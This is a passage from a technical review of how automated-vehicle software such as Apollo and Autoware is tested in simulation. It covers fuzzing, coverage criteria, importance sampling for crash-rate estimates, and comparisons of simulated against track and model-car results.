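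AV-Fuzzer's developers compared it with purely random manoeuvres and with a search that used reinforcement learning to learn from earlier runs which disturbances lead to failure. They ran each method for ten hours on a motorway and ten on a city road.

| Method | Violations, motorway | Violations, city | Distinct types in 200 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random manoeuvres | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Reinforcement learning | 3 | 2 | 2 |
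| AV-Fuzzer | 5 | 8 | 5 |

The number of violation types is a fairer comparison than the total number of violations, because AV-Fuzzer searches around its near misses, so several of its violations may be versions of one fault.

In one type of failure, a vehicle overtakes Apollo, cuts in closely and slows down, and Apollo hits it from behind. Apollo had detected the vehicle early but did not anticipate the cut-in. The developers point to a similar collision that Pony.ai reported to the California authorities, in which a Tesla tried to merge in front of Pony.ai's test car. They argue that a human would usually have noticed the signs and braked. However, they did not test human drivers in the same scenario, so how much Apollo is to blame is debatable.

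In another type of failure, Apollo starts to overtake two slow vehicles along one long curve. When the first vehicle speeds up, Apollo extends the curve to go around it as well, and ends up driving between two lanes until it hits the second vehicle. In a third type, a slow vehicle drifts into Apollo's lane, and Apollo fails to predict its path and brakes too late.

The first two of these collisions came from prediction and planning, although the perception software was also running. This is partly because AV-Fuzzer did not vary the weather or the appearance of objects, so it had little chance of exposing, for example, a detector that fails in low sun. A search designed around perception found Apollo's collision with a deer in the 2024 tests described in the previous section.

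After the first 20 hours, AV-Fuzzer ran for another 180 and found 46 more violations, all of the same five types. Its developers take this as a sign that the search was saturated. If the 46 were independent, we could say with 95% confidence that new types make up at most about 6% of the violations this search can find. They are not fully independent, for the reason given above. The conclusion also covers only two stretches of road and three kinds of manoeuvre.

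### Coverage

A coverage criterion measures the share of relevant situations that a set of tests has covered, much as code coverage does for the lines of a program. There are too many possible driving scenarios for complete coverage. If each of the 32 attributes in Ul Haq and colleagues' scenarios had only two values, there would be 2³², or about 4.3 billion, combinations. At 25 minutes each, testing them all would take one computer about 200,000 years.

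Their 90 scenarios instead covered every pair of values. A smaller example shows what this misses. Four scenarios are enough to cover every pair of values for light, road surface and pedestrian:

| Scenario | Light | Road | Pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Day | Dry | None |
| 2 | Day | Wet | Crossing |
| 3 | Dusk | Dry | Crossing |
| 4 | Dusk | Wet | None |

The set includes dusk with a wet road, dusk with a pedestrian, and a wet road with a pedestrian, but no test combines all three. A car that can cope with either a late detection or a longer braking distance, but not both together, passes all four tests.

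The gap grows with more values. Three attributes with five values each have 125 combinations, and 90 scenarios can include at most 90 of them. A single value can also stand for a range, as SMIRK's speed classes did. "Other vehicle at medium distance" could mean 85, 90 or 95 metres, and Apollo collided at only one of these. Pairwise coverage also omits any attribute that the testers did not list.

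Li, Sifakis and colleagues set a useful standard for coverage measures, which is that two sets of tests with the same coverage should give about the same result. Pairwise coverage does not meet this standard when a failure depends on three attributes, because two sets of 90 scenarios could both cover every pair while only one contains the combination that causes the failure.

They hope to reduce the problem by dividing every journey into a few simple situations and testing each thoroughly. Under certain assumptions about the driving software, safe behaviour in each situation implies a safe journey. But a few hard tests can stand in for the rest only if the software also behaves consistently as gaps grow, and Apollo did not.

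### Do billions of simulated miles prove safety?

Joseph Sifakis, a co-author of the four-system study and a winner of the 2007 Turing Award, raises this as a general objection to the mileage figures that companies publish. In *对话图灵奖得主希发基思* ("A conversation with Turing Award winner Sifakis"), an October 2026 interview for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, Xiao Yisi (肖逸思, 2026) asked him about an American company's claim of 10 to 11 billion simulated miles without an accident. He dismissed it as technically meaningless.

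He argues that simulated miles have no value as evidence unless the company relates them to real driving and states the weather, road conditions and vehicle configuration. He also argues that engineers need a criterion that shows the tests have covered the possible dangerous situations. Such criteria exist for traditional software but not for automated vehicles, so in his view nobody has a scientific basis for declaring a robotaxi safe.

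He adds that a car performs about 15 different manoeuvres. Engineers can verify each one separately, but they also have to verify the combinations, which is harder. There are 15⁵, or about 760,000, possible sequences of five manoeuvres, not counting variations in speed or distance.

Sifakis has a stake in how regulators answer this question. In June 2026 he became chief scientific adviser to the AI centre of CaoCao Mobility, a Chinese ride-hailing company that plans to have 100,000 robotaxis by 2030. In the interview he prefers China's approach of rules and compliance tests to the American reliance on manufacturers' figures. His point about mileage holds regardless. A car could drive ten billion miles on an empty motorway without meeting a pedestrian, and nobody can tell from the total alone whether the miles were driven that way.

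The second part of his argument is too strong if it means that only complete coverage can support a safety claim. A random sample of scenarios that matches real traffic can put an upper limit on how often a car fails, even though it leaves most combinations untested. This approach would still need a simulator that behaves like the real world, and a very large sample if failures are rare.

Finding failures is useful even without a coverage criterion. Apollo's developers can correct its timing at a yellow light without knowing what share of all junctions the testers tried. But they need to check that the fault is in the car and not in the simulation, which may require a test on a track.

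A search that finds nothing is harder to interpret. The AV-Fuzzer paper notes that the driving system may be robust or the search may have been too short. In the paper's comparison, random testing found no violation in ten hours on the motorway, which allows about 167 runs at 3.6 minutes each. This implies, at 95% confidence, that fewer than about 1.8% of such random scenarios end in a violation. AV-Fuzzer found five violations by the same software on the same road. Both results can be correct, because a guided search may still easily reach failures that are rare among random scenarios.

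The 1.8% limit has no equivalent for a guided search, because each scenario depends on the ones before it. If AV-Fuzzer found no failures, that would be better evidence of their absence than if random testing found none, but only because AV-Fuzzer has found failures that random testing missed. Developers could measure how well a search finds faults in their own car's software by planting 20 known faults in copies of it, such as a planner that ignores slow vehicles, and counting how many the search finds in its usual time. If it finds 19, then finding nothing in the real software is good evidence that the software has no similar fault, but if it finds six, finding nothing is weak evidence. Either way, the result does not cover faults unlike the planted ones, such as a detector that fails on an object missing from the simulator.

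## Estimating a crash rate from accelerated simulation

A guided search can show that a car crashes in certain scenarios, but not how often it will crash on the road. The direct way to measure that rate is to drive the car in ordinary traffic and count the crashes. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organization RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far test cars would have to drive to do this.

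### Hundreds of millions of miles

The number of failure-free miles, n, follows from practically the same formula that ISO 21448 uses for fleet tests. Here p is the highest acceptable failure rate per mile and C is the confidence level:

n = −ln(1 − C) / p

American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so at 95% confidence

n = 3.0 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles.

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover the required distance. This is the best case, because it assumes that nobody dies. If the testers decide in advance to accept one death, the distance rises to about 435 million miles.

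| Aim, at 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show that the rate is no higher than this, with no events in the test | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Measure the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Show that the car is 20% better than human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

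Measuring a rate to within 20% requires (1.96 / 0.2)² ≈ 96 events, whatever the rate. The last row assumes that the car really is 20% better and that the test has an 80% chance of showing it. Google's test cars, the largest example in the report, covered 1.3 million miles between 2009 and 2015.

Driving these miles in an ordinary simulation removes the danger but doesn't reduce the number of miles needed. If the simulated traffic is as safe as real traffic, nearly all the computing time goes to simulating uneventful miles. Kalra and Paddock recommended developing other methods, including accelerated tests and simulation, but expected some uncertainty to remain.

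### Importance sampling

Developers can save most of this time with importance sampling, which makes dangerous events more common in the simulation and corrects for the change afterwards. *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios* (2016) describes an early version, which starts from statistics on how people change lanes, shifts them towards riskier manoeuvres, and uses the size of the shift to convert the simulated results into a real-world rate.

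The correction is a weight for each run:

w(x) = f(x) / q(x),

where f(x) is the probability of run x in real traffic and q(x) its probability in the simulation. To estimate the crash rate, the tester adds up the weights of the runs that end in a crash and divides by the number of all runs.

Suppose another vehicle cuts in sharply in 1 real run out of 10,000, and the simulator produces such a cut-in in 1 run out of 10. Each run with a cut-in then has a weight of 0.0001 / 0.1 = 0.001. In 1,000 simulated runs there are 100 cut-ins, and 20 of them end in a crash. If the car has no other crashes, the estimate is

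20 × 0.001 / 1,000 = 0.00002,

or 2 crashes in 100,000 runs. An ordinary simulation would need about a million runs to produce the same 20 crashes.

The method's one formal condition, stated in *A Versatile Approach to Evaluating and Testing Automated Vehicles* (2017), is that the real and simulated probabilities cover the same set of events. If the simulator never produces a cut-in from the left, no weight can account for the crashes those cut-ins cause.

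### Errors that more runs do not reveal

The weight depends on a model of traffic, and the 20 crashes depend on a model of the car. Suppose cut-ins are really three times as common as the traffic model assumes, and the real car crashes in 40% of them instead of 20%. The true rate is then

0.0003 × 0.4 = 0.00012,

or 12 in 100,000, six times the estimate. Nothing in the simulation would indicate this. With 1,000 runs, the 95% confidence interval is about 1.1 to 2.9 crashes in 100,000. With 100,000 runs it narrows to about 1.9 to 2.1, so the result looks more reliable although it is just as wrong.

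A simulated crash rate can be wrong for three reasons, and each calls for a different remedy.

**Sampling error comes from having too few runs.** More runs reduce it, but the confidence interval can understate how large it is. Suppose the car also crashes in 1 of 100,000 runs without a cut-in, from a cause the testers did not think to make more common. The true rate is then 3 in 100,000. A test of 1,000 runs has a 99% chance of containing no such crash, which leaves the estimate at about 2 in 100,000. In the remaining 1% of cases, the crash has a weight of 0.9999 / 0.9 = 1.11, and the estimate jumps to about 113 in 100,000. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions would be correct, but the developers run the test only once. *Enhanced Importance Sampling through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows* (2025) also warns that the method can fail when the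 simulated events cover the real ones poorly, because the weights become very uneven.

**Error in the traffic model** causes the factor of three in the example. It is hard to avoid because crashes result from unusual behaviour, which is rare in recordings. *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (2025) compares two ways of modelling the randomness in how people drive. Simulations using a normal distribution, in which large deviations are extremely rare, produced significantly too few crashes, while those using a power law, which allows more large deviations, produced crash rates statistically indistinguishable from the baseline.

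Once developers know that a frequency is wrong, they can correct the estimate without new simulation runs. If new recordings show that cut-ins happen in 3 runs out of 10,000, the weight becomes 0.003, and the same 20 crashes give an estimate of 6 in 100,000.

**Error in the simulated vehicle and sensors** could explain why the real car crashes twice as often after a cut-in. Its brakes may be weaker than the simulated ones, or its detector may report the other vehicle late. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) found that software-in-the-loop tests underestimate how much real driving varies, because the simulated car's motion is too idealized. New weights don't correct this error, so the developers have to improve the simulator and repeat the runs.

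### Background traffic that learns when to interfere

A cut-in is one event, but a real drive involves many vehicles, each of which can act at any moment. Feng, Sun and colleagues extended importance sampling to such drives in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), the best-known demonstration of the method for automated vehicles.

The University of Michigan team first built a model of ordinary traffic from two large collections of recorded driving. Every tenth of a second, the model gives each surrounding vehicle a probability for each of 33 actions: a left lane change, a right lane change, and 31 accelerations between −4 and 2 metres per second squared. The team had to replace the standard drivers in their traffic simulator, SUMO, because those drivers never crash.

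For the accelerated version, a formula identifies the vehicle that could most endanger the tested car and the manoeuvre with which it could do so. A neural network then sets the probability of that manoeuvre, anywhere between 0.1% and 99.9%. All the other vehicles continue to drive normally. The weight of a whole run is the product of the weights of its steps,

w = (p_1 / q_1) × (p_2 / q_2) × ... × (p_T / q_T),

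where p_t is the probability of the other vehicles' actions at step t in ordinary traffic and q_t their probability in the accelerated version. At a step without interference, the two are equal and the factor is 1.

The network has to alter probabilities sparingly. Suppose it raises the probability of a cut-in from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10 at 50 moments of a drive, and the cut-in never happens. Each moment multiplies the drive's weight by 1.11, bringing it to about 190. If the drive then ends in an unrelated crash, that crash counts as much in the estimate as 190,000 crashes with a weight of 0.001 each.

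Feng and colleagues trained the network by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and receives a reward for good results. The reward was higher when the estimated crash rate varied less. Crashes are so rare that a network trained on all the data would hardly learn anything, so the team discarded the moments when no action by another vehicle could noticeably change the risk. For a two-lane motorway, these moments made up 99.78% of time steps. The team calls this approach dense reinforcement learning.

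In one of their experiments, a learned test underestimated the crash rate when the network chose the manoeuvres it was learning from. If such a network stops trying a manoeuvre that would cause crashes, its own data will never show the omission. The team avoided this by collecting the training data with a fixed rule that triggered the dangerous manoeuvre with a probability of 1%.

### How much faster the accelerated tests were

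Feng and colleagues counted how many tests it takes to estimate the crash rate to within 30%, at 90% confidence. Without acceleration, this requires about 30 crashes. Their simulated car, controlled by a driving model called AV-I, crashed about once in 6.3 million tests on a 400-metre stretch of motorway, so unaccelerated simulation needed about 190 million tests.

| Setting | Ordinary tests needed | Accelerated tests needed | Acceleration |
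|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated motorway, 400 m, two lanes | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Simulated motorway, 25 km, three lanes | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
| Simulated roundabout in Germany | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 times |
| Real car, motorway track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 times |
| Real car, urban track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 times |

The article claims an acceleration by a factor of 10³ to 10⁵. Only the two track tests reach the upper end, and they used a simpler traffic model than the simulations. With the original model, the track tests would still have needed around 10,000 laps, which the team considered too many for a university group. A developer who wants realistic traffic can therefore expect a factor of about one or two thousand. On the two-lane motorway, that still reduces the simulated distance from 76 million kilometres to 36,000.

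Accelerated traffic increases the crash rate by more than it speeds up the test. AV-I crashed about 20,000 times as often in the accelerated traffic as in the ordinary traffic, but the test was only 2,100 times as fast. At that crash rate, 91,000 accelerated tests contain about 290 crashes, while 30 crashes in ordinary traffic would give the same precision. More crashes are needed in accelerated traffic because their weights are uneven and many of them hardly affect the estimate.

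### A real car among simulated vehicles

For the track tests, the team used a Lincoln MKZ running an earlier version of Autoware, one of the systems in the four-system study. The car drove on two tracks in Michigan: a four-kilometre motorway loop at the American Center for Mobility, and the urban Mcity track, which has junctions and roundabouts. The Lincoln was the only physical vehicle. SUMO simulated the others on a digital copy of the track, received the Lincoln's position by radio and sent back the positions of the simulated vehicles. The delay averaged 33 milliseconds, during which a car at 65 miles per hour travels about a metre.

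This is a vehicle-in-the-loop test, so the steering, brakes, tyres and on-board computer are real. To reach the stated precision at Mcity, at least a fifth of the 117 tests must have ended in a crash. The Lincoln could crash without damage because the other vehicle was virtual.

Autoware took the other vehicles' positions from the radio messages, so the car did not have to detect them, although the team also drew them into its camera images. The measured rate therefore reflects planning, control and the physical car but, as in the four-system study, leaves out errors by a perception network.

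### What the checks covered

The strongest check compared 3.15 million accelerated tests with 234 million ordinary simulated tests on the two-lane motorway. After weighting, the crash rates agreed for each type of crash, such as rear-end and sideswipe, as did the distributions of impact speed and several near-miss measures. When the team replaced AV-I with a different driving model, without retraining the network, accelerated simulation still gave an accurate estimate, about a thousand times faster than ordinary simulation.

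This is good evidence that the weighting works, but at AV-I's crash rate, the benchmark's 234 million ordinary tests contain only about 37 crashes. That is enough to check the overall rate to within about a third. The comparison for each crash type is less precise.

All these checks concern sampling error. Feng and colleagues define an unbiased estimate as one with the same expected value as ordinary simulation, which uses the same traffic model. They argue that the simulation results can represent real-world safety because the traffic model is based entirely on recorded driving. This is the weakest step in the article, because recordings of everyday driving contain few crashes and the model has to extrapolate to the situations that determine the result. The tests also varied only the road layout and the other vehicles, not the weather or the light.

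### A traffic model tuned to crash statistics

The same Michigan group has since added human error to the traffic model (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*). Each simulated driver has some probability of overlooking one of the six nearest vehicles for a while. The group repeatedly adjusts the probabilities of the various errors and reruns the traffic until the simulated mix of crash types resembles that in crash statistics.

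In a companion paper, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) report that the simulated human drivers have 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's records. The group had tuned the model to crash statistics, which makes the agreement less impressive.

Two errors can also cancel out in this comparison. Suppose the model contains three times too many dangerous cut-ins, but its drivers crash after a cut-in only a third as often as real drivers do. The simulated human crash rate would then be correct. An automated car that replaced one of those drivers would still face three times too many cut-ins, so its estimated crash rate would be too high.

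Liu and colleagues used this traffic to test Autoware.Universe, a newer version of Autoware, in a simulated Mcity. After about 3,500 laps, they estimated 3.01 crashes per thousand miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. Part of the difference may arise because the simulated figure includes impacts at less than five miles per hour, many of which would never appear in official records. Kalra and Paddock cite an estimate that including unreported crashes would double the American crash rate. Doubling the Michigan rate in the same way would reduce the factor from 1,000 to about 500.

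Importance sampling is unnecessary for a car this unsafe. At one crash every 330 miles, ordinary simulation would produce 30 crashes in about 10,000 miles. For a car as safe as a human driver, it would take ten million miles, and the acceleration would make much difference only in that case. The result is useful for Autoware's developers, but it is not a demanding test of the method.

The tests again gave Autoware the true positions of all vehicles. Liu and colleagues name the simulated sensors and the realism of human behaviour as the two main sources of the gap between simulation and reality.

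Another weakness is that the program rates a manoeuvre by how likely a human driver in the tested car's place would be to crash, so it increases the probability of situations that are difficult for people. An automated car can also fail in situations that people handle easily. In one simulated lap, another vehicle edged slightly into a small roundabout, and Autoware computed a new path around it but then stayed where it was. The group found this fault, and Autoware's developers fixed it. But if a rare fault of this kind led to crashes, they would mostly occur in runs with a weight near 1, like the crash without a cut-in in the example above, and a test of ordinary length would probably miss them. DNNs are likely to add such faults, since the colour of a lorry may cause a detector to fail but hardly affects a human driver.

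### A commercial lorry and assumed sensor errors

Most of this research uses open-source or simplified driving software, which often causes crashes. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) tests the planner of a commercial driverless lorry. Several of its authors work for Torc Robotics, which develops automated lorries. In the main scenario, a vehicle cuts in ahead of the lorry, and the planner receives that vehicle's position with random errors.

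A simple driving model crashed in 40% of ordinary simulated runs, while the commercial planner did not crash in 2,000. Two guided methods then searched for sensor errors that would make the planner crash. One, adaptive stress testing, caused a crash in 95% of 300 runs. The other, which trains a generative model on the most dangerous runs so far, caused nine crashes in 300 runs.

The 95% gives almost no information about the lorry's crash rate. According to the model of sensor errors, the errors that stress testing found were vastly less likely than those that caused the nine crashes, so they would add almost nothing to a weighted estimate. Warner and colleagues use the methods to find and classify failures and don't calculate a crash rate. However, the 2,000 ordinary runs produced no crashes, so the planner crashes in less than about 0.15% of such cut-ins, at 95% confidence, provided that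 the model of sensor errors is right.

Warner and colleagues based this model on the largest sensor errors they would allow, rather than on measurements of the lorry's sensors. For a vehicle 50 metres ahead, the error along the road has a standard deviation of two metres. They argue that a real sensor with smaller errors should be at least as safe, but this holds only if its errors change as quickly as the simulated ones. The model apparently draws a new error at every time step, so errors in opposite directions tend to cancel out. A sensor that places the other vehicle one metre too far away for three seconds has smaller errors but may be more dangerous, for the same reason that consecutive missed detections are worse than scattered ones.

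### From test failures to road risk

*Behavioral Safety Assessment* also tested Autoware.Universe in deliberately difficult scenarios. In tests where a pedestrian crossed away from a crosswalk, the system hit the pedestrian 79% of the time. As with the failure rates in the four-system study, converting this figure into crashes per mile requires knowing how common the situation is.

Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, make this objection to scenario tests in general. They define the quantity that matters as the probability of failure in a scenario drawn at random from real operation. In a simplified form with separate scenarios, it is

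θ = Op(x_1) · I(x_1) + Op(x_2) · I(x_2) + ...,

where Op(x) is how often scenario x occurs in operation and I(x) is 1 if the car fails in it and 0 otherwise. A coverage measure contains no Op(x), so even complete coverage leaves θ unknown. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) similarly criticizes studies that publish failure rates without evidence that the rates reflect real-world outcomes.

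The frequencies also matter for deciding what to repair. Zhao and colleagues recall a study of large IBM software systems in which more than 60% of the faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation. Repairing 100 such faults prevents one failure in 50 years, while repairing a single fault that causes a failure every five years prevents ten. A search that rewards testers for the number of faults found could therefore lead them to spend their time on faults that rarely cause failures. Importance sampling avoids this because its weights show how much each kind of crash contributes to the total crash rate.

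Accelerated simulation doesn't solve the other problem that Zhao and colleagues raise, which is that developers have no rigorous way to work out what a simulator's lack of realism means for risk on the road. Zhao and colleagues offer a measure of how well simulated and real test results agree, but only as a first step.

Developers can partly check the simulation against near misses, which are common enough for a modest fleet to record. If the simulation predicts 100 near misses in 100,000 miles and the real cars have 300, then the traffic model, the simulated car or both are wrong, by a factor of three overall. But the comparison won't show whether the real car is also twice as likely as the simulated one to turn a near miss into a crash. To check a simulated death rate directly, developers would need the hundreds of millions of road miles that the simulation was supposed to replace, and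 only the operator of a large robotaxi fleet could collect them.

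## The same tests in simulation, on a track and on a small car

An individual scenario is much easier to check than a crash rate, because testers can set it up with a physical vehicle and see whether the result matches the simulation. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviews 235 studies that measure the gap between simulation and reality or try to reduce it. About three quarters try to reduce it, but only 61 of the 235 combine different kinds of measure, such as the realism of the images and the safety of the resulting drive. Many studies can therefore show that a simulator looks or moves more like reality without showing that its passes and failures have become more reliable.

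The gap has four main sources. Simulated camera images and lidar points differ from what real sensors record. The simulated car may steer, accelerate or brake differently from the real one. Delays may be shorter in simulation, because a real computer takes time to process an image and real brakes take time to respond. Finally, real pedestrians and drivers do things that simulated ones don't. In the equations of the first section, sensor errors belong to g, while errors in the vehicle and other road users belong to f. Neither includes delay, because the equations apply each command in the same step as the image that prompted it.

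### A hesitating pedestrian on a test track

Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, repeated simulated tests with a full-size car. In the tests, a Lincoln MKZ running Apollo 3.5 turns right at a junction and meets a pedestrian who starts to cross, hesitates and walks on. The team scanned a test site in California with lidar and cameras and built a digital copy of it for the LGSVL simulator. They varied when the pedestrian sets off, how far she walks before hesitating and how long she hesitates. The car's centre had to stay more than 2.5 metres from the pedestrian's throughout. The car failed 2% of the 1,294 simulated tests.

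They chose seven of these tests for the track. Two were unsafe in simulation. Three were safe but close to unsafe ones, so a slightly different start could have led to a failure. The last two were safe, and so were all similar tests. On the track, a dummy on a motor-driven platform played the pedestrian. Eight people needed half a day to set up and another half day for about 25 runs, of which 23 appear in the results.

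| | Safe on the track | Unsafe on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Safe in simulation | 14 runs | 1 run (false pass) |
| Unsafe in simulation | 3 runs (false alarms) | 5 runs |

The simulated result held in 93% of the runs that were safe in simulation and in 62.5% of those that were unsafe in simulation. One of the five unsafe runs in the bottom row was a collision. Not all of the other four were near misses, because the rule measures distance from the centre of the car, which is much longer than it is wide. A pedestrian 2.4 metres from the centre could be 30 centimetres from the front bumper or about 1.5 metres from the door.

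In the false pass, the car came within 1.94 metres of the dummy, compared with 5.85 metres in simulation. The simulated distance was larger than in one of the two tests chosen as clearly safe, so ranking the seven tests by simulated distance would have placed this one among the safest. The team had classed it as marginal because similar tests had failed, and in this case those failures were a better warning than the simulated distance.

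Fremont and colleagues replayed the car's records and traced four of the six unsafe runs to planning, mostly to Apollo's repeated switching between yielding and going first. They attributed one to a wrong prediction of where the pedestrian would walk. The collision happened after Apollo's perception software, which contains DNNs, had missed the dummy for at least a second. They diagnosed only the track runs, so the car may have failed for different reasons in simulation and on the track, even where the results agree.

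Part of the disagreement came from the track equipment. A person started the dummy by hand when a countdown ended, so it did not always set off at the planned moment. To correct for this, the team entered values measured in four track runs into the simulator and ran each test five more times. The paths then had similar shapes, but at the worst point the simulated and real drives were still 5 to 11 units apart, on a scale that counts a metre and a second as equal. The simulated car also turned more sharply than the real one, perhaps because the simulator did not properly model a slight uphill slope.

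The five repeated simulations of each test also differed from one another, by 1 to 4 units. LGSVL always gives the same output for the same input, so this variation came from Apollo or its connection to the simulator. A mismatch between one simulated run and one track run may therefore be due partly to random variation as well as to errors in the simulation.

### Why false passes matter more for release

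A false alarm wastes engineers' time, because they repeat the failed scenario on the track and find that the car copes. Many false alarms may also lead them to adjust the car to faults in the simulator. But engineers usually discover that an alarm was false, because a failure gives them a reason to investigate. They don't have the same reason to repeat a test that the car passed, so a false pass can remain hidden until the car is on the road.

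There are also far more passes than failures to check. Of the 1,294 simulated tests, about 26 were unsafe and 1,268 safe. At 25 runs a day, a team could repeat all the failures on the track in about a day but would need ten working weeks to repeat the passes.

If the shares measured on the track applied to all 1,294 tests, 16 of the 26 simulated failures would be real, and the simulator would have missed about 85 others. The 85 is probably too high, because ten of the 15 track runs in the top row used tests chosen for being close to a failure. But even if only 2% of the simulated passes were false, the simulator would have missed 25 failures, more than the 16 it correctly found.

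Fifteen runs are too few to tell whether the rate is anywhere near 2%. Suppose there had been no false pass at all. If the true false-pass rate is p, the probability of this result is

(1 − p)¹⁵,

which falls to 5% when p is about 18%. At 95% confidence, a test with no false passes in 15 trials therefore still allows a true rate of up to 18%. With the one false pass that did occur, the limit rises to 28%. To bring it down to 1%, a team would need about 300 physical runs without a false pass.

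These limits assume 15 independent runs, but the runs were repeats of only five tests, so the real uncertainty is larger. The limits also apply only to this junction and this kind of pedestrian.

### A model car and its digital twin

Physical runs are much cheaper with a small car. *Mind the Gap!* (Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella, 2021) used a Donkey Car, the one-sixteenth-scale radio-controlled car from the replication described earlier. The study copied the car's 11-metre track into a simulator and matched the simulated camera to the real one in height, field of view and image rate.

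The team trained two versions of each of three network designs for steering the car (DAVE-2, Chauffeur and Epoch), one on simulated images and one on images from the physical track. All six networks drove 50 laps in the environment they were trained for without leaving the road. The team then altered the images during driving with 19 effects, such as blur, fog and changed brightness, each at five strengths. Each network drove one lap under each condition, making 285 laps in simulation and 285 on the physical track.

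| | Completed without leaving the physical track | Left the physical track |
|---|---|---|
| Completed in simulation | 61 | 25 |
| Failed in simulation | about 18 | about 181 |

The top row contains published counts. The bottom row follows from the totals in another of the paper's tables, which differ slightly from those in the first.

The physical car failed in 25 (29%) of the 86 conditions that the simulated car had passed. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 20% to 40%, so the rate for this set-up is too high to be negligible. Simulated failures were much more reliable than simulated passes, since about nine in ten also occurred on the physical track.

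The simulator's errors depended on the disturbance. When the testers changed brightness, contrast or colour saturation, the cars completed 18 of 45 laps in simulation but only 7 of 45 on the physical track. When they reduced image resolution, the cars completed fewer laps in simulation (30) than on the track (35). These opposite errors partly cancel out, so the totals look fairly close, at 88 completed laps in simulation and 79 on the track.

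The team also tried adversarial images, which contain small changes designed to make a network steer the wrong way. The simulated cars completed 4 of 36 laps and the physical cars completed 14. Because no attack did more damage on the physical track than in simulation, Stocco and colleagues concluded that developers can reliably test such attacks in simulation alone. That conclusion is too strong, because a false pass was possible only in the four laps that the simulated cars completed. The physical cars completed those four as well, but finding no false passes in four trials is consistent with a true rate of up to 53%.

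Comparing only steering angles would have missed most of the gap between the simulated and physical tests. The distributions of steering angles were statistically indistinguishable, but the cars' positions in the lane differed. A distribution shows how often a network steers at each angle but not when, and steering two degrees left just before a bend has a different effect from doing so just after it.

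The comparison is also indirect because the simulated and physical cars used networks with the same design but different training images and parameters. Some disagreements may come from this difference in training, and others from chance, since there was only one lap per condition. A developer preparing a release would have to run the same trained network in simulation and on the physical car, and unfamiliar simulated images could cause additional errors.

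The study offers a way to choose which simulated passes to repeat in physical tests. The testers had each network compute the steering angle several times for the same image, with random parts of the network switched off, and used the spread of the answers to measure uncertainty. Repeating only the 42 most uncertain passes would have found 21 of the 25 false ones. This would have roughly halved the number of physical tests, but the other four false passes were among the 44 skipped.

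### Replacing one part of the simulation at a time

The two experiments described so far compare a whole simulation with a whole physical test, so they cannot show which source of the gap caused a wrong result. For *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, a team in Munich made parts of the test real one at a time. They drove a Donkey Car with a camera and a depth sensor around real obstacles and compared the results with those of software-in-the-loop tests. They also ran two intermediate kinds of test. In vehicle-in-the-loop tests, the simulator generated all the real car's sensor data. In mixed-reality tests, the car used its real sensors and the simulator added obstacles to their data.

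One driving system was an end-to-end DAVE-2 network trained on real images to keep its lane and go around obstacles. The other was a modular system that finds obstacles without a DNN, by grouping nearby depth points. On the easy course, the obstacles stood on straight stretches. On the hard course, one stood in a bend and another just after it. The third course was in a different room. The table gives the number of failed runs.

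| System and course | Real | Software-in-the-loop | Vehicle-in-the-loop | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end, easy | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| End-to-end, hard | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| End-to-end, other room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | – | 3 of 3 |
| Modular, easy | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular, hard | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Modular, other room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | – | 0 of 3 |

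The same end-to-end network produced only false alarms on the hard course and only false passes in the other room. The results from the other room don't fit Stocco's summary of the experiment in his 2026 lecture, which is that end-to-end systems look worse in simulation and modular ones look better. A developer who had seen only the hard course might have concluded that the simulator was too strict, which would have been wrong in the other room.

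The simulated images seem to have caused the false alarms. The end-to-end network failed all five vehicle-in-the-loop runs even though the real car was moving, so errors in the simulated car's motion cannot be the main cause. It passed all five mixed-reality runs, in which most of each image came from the real camera.

For the modular system, the team replaced the obstacle detection with the true positions of the obstacles. The car then passed all eight runs on the hard course, both in simulation and in reality. The average distance between the real and simulated paths, measured by a method based on their largest separation, fell from 1.37 metres to 0.25 metres. This suggests that detection caused the four real failures, which the simulation had not reproduced because its depth sensor data had too little noise.

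The numbers are small here too. If the modular system's true failure rate were the same in simulation and reality, a difference as large as 0 of 8 against 4 of 8 would still occur about 8% of the time. The difference between 2 of 8 and 4 of 8 is no evidence that vehicle-in-the-loop testing is worse than mixed reality. The perception explanation is more convincing than these counts alone, because the failures disappeared when the team removed perception from the test.

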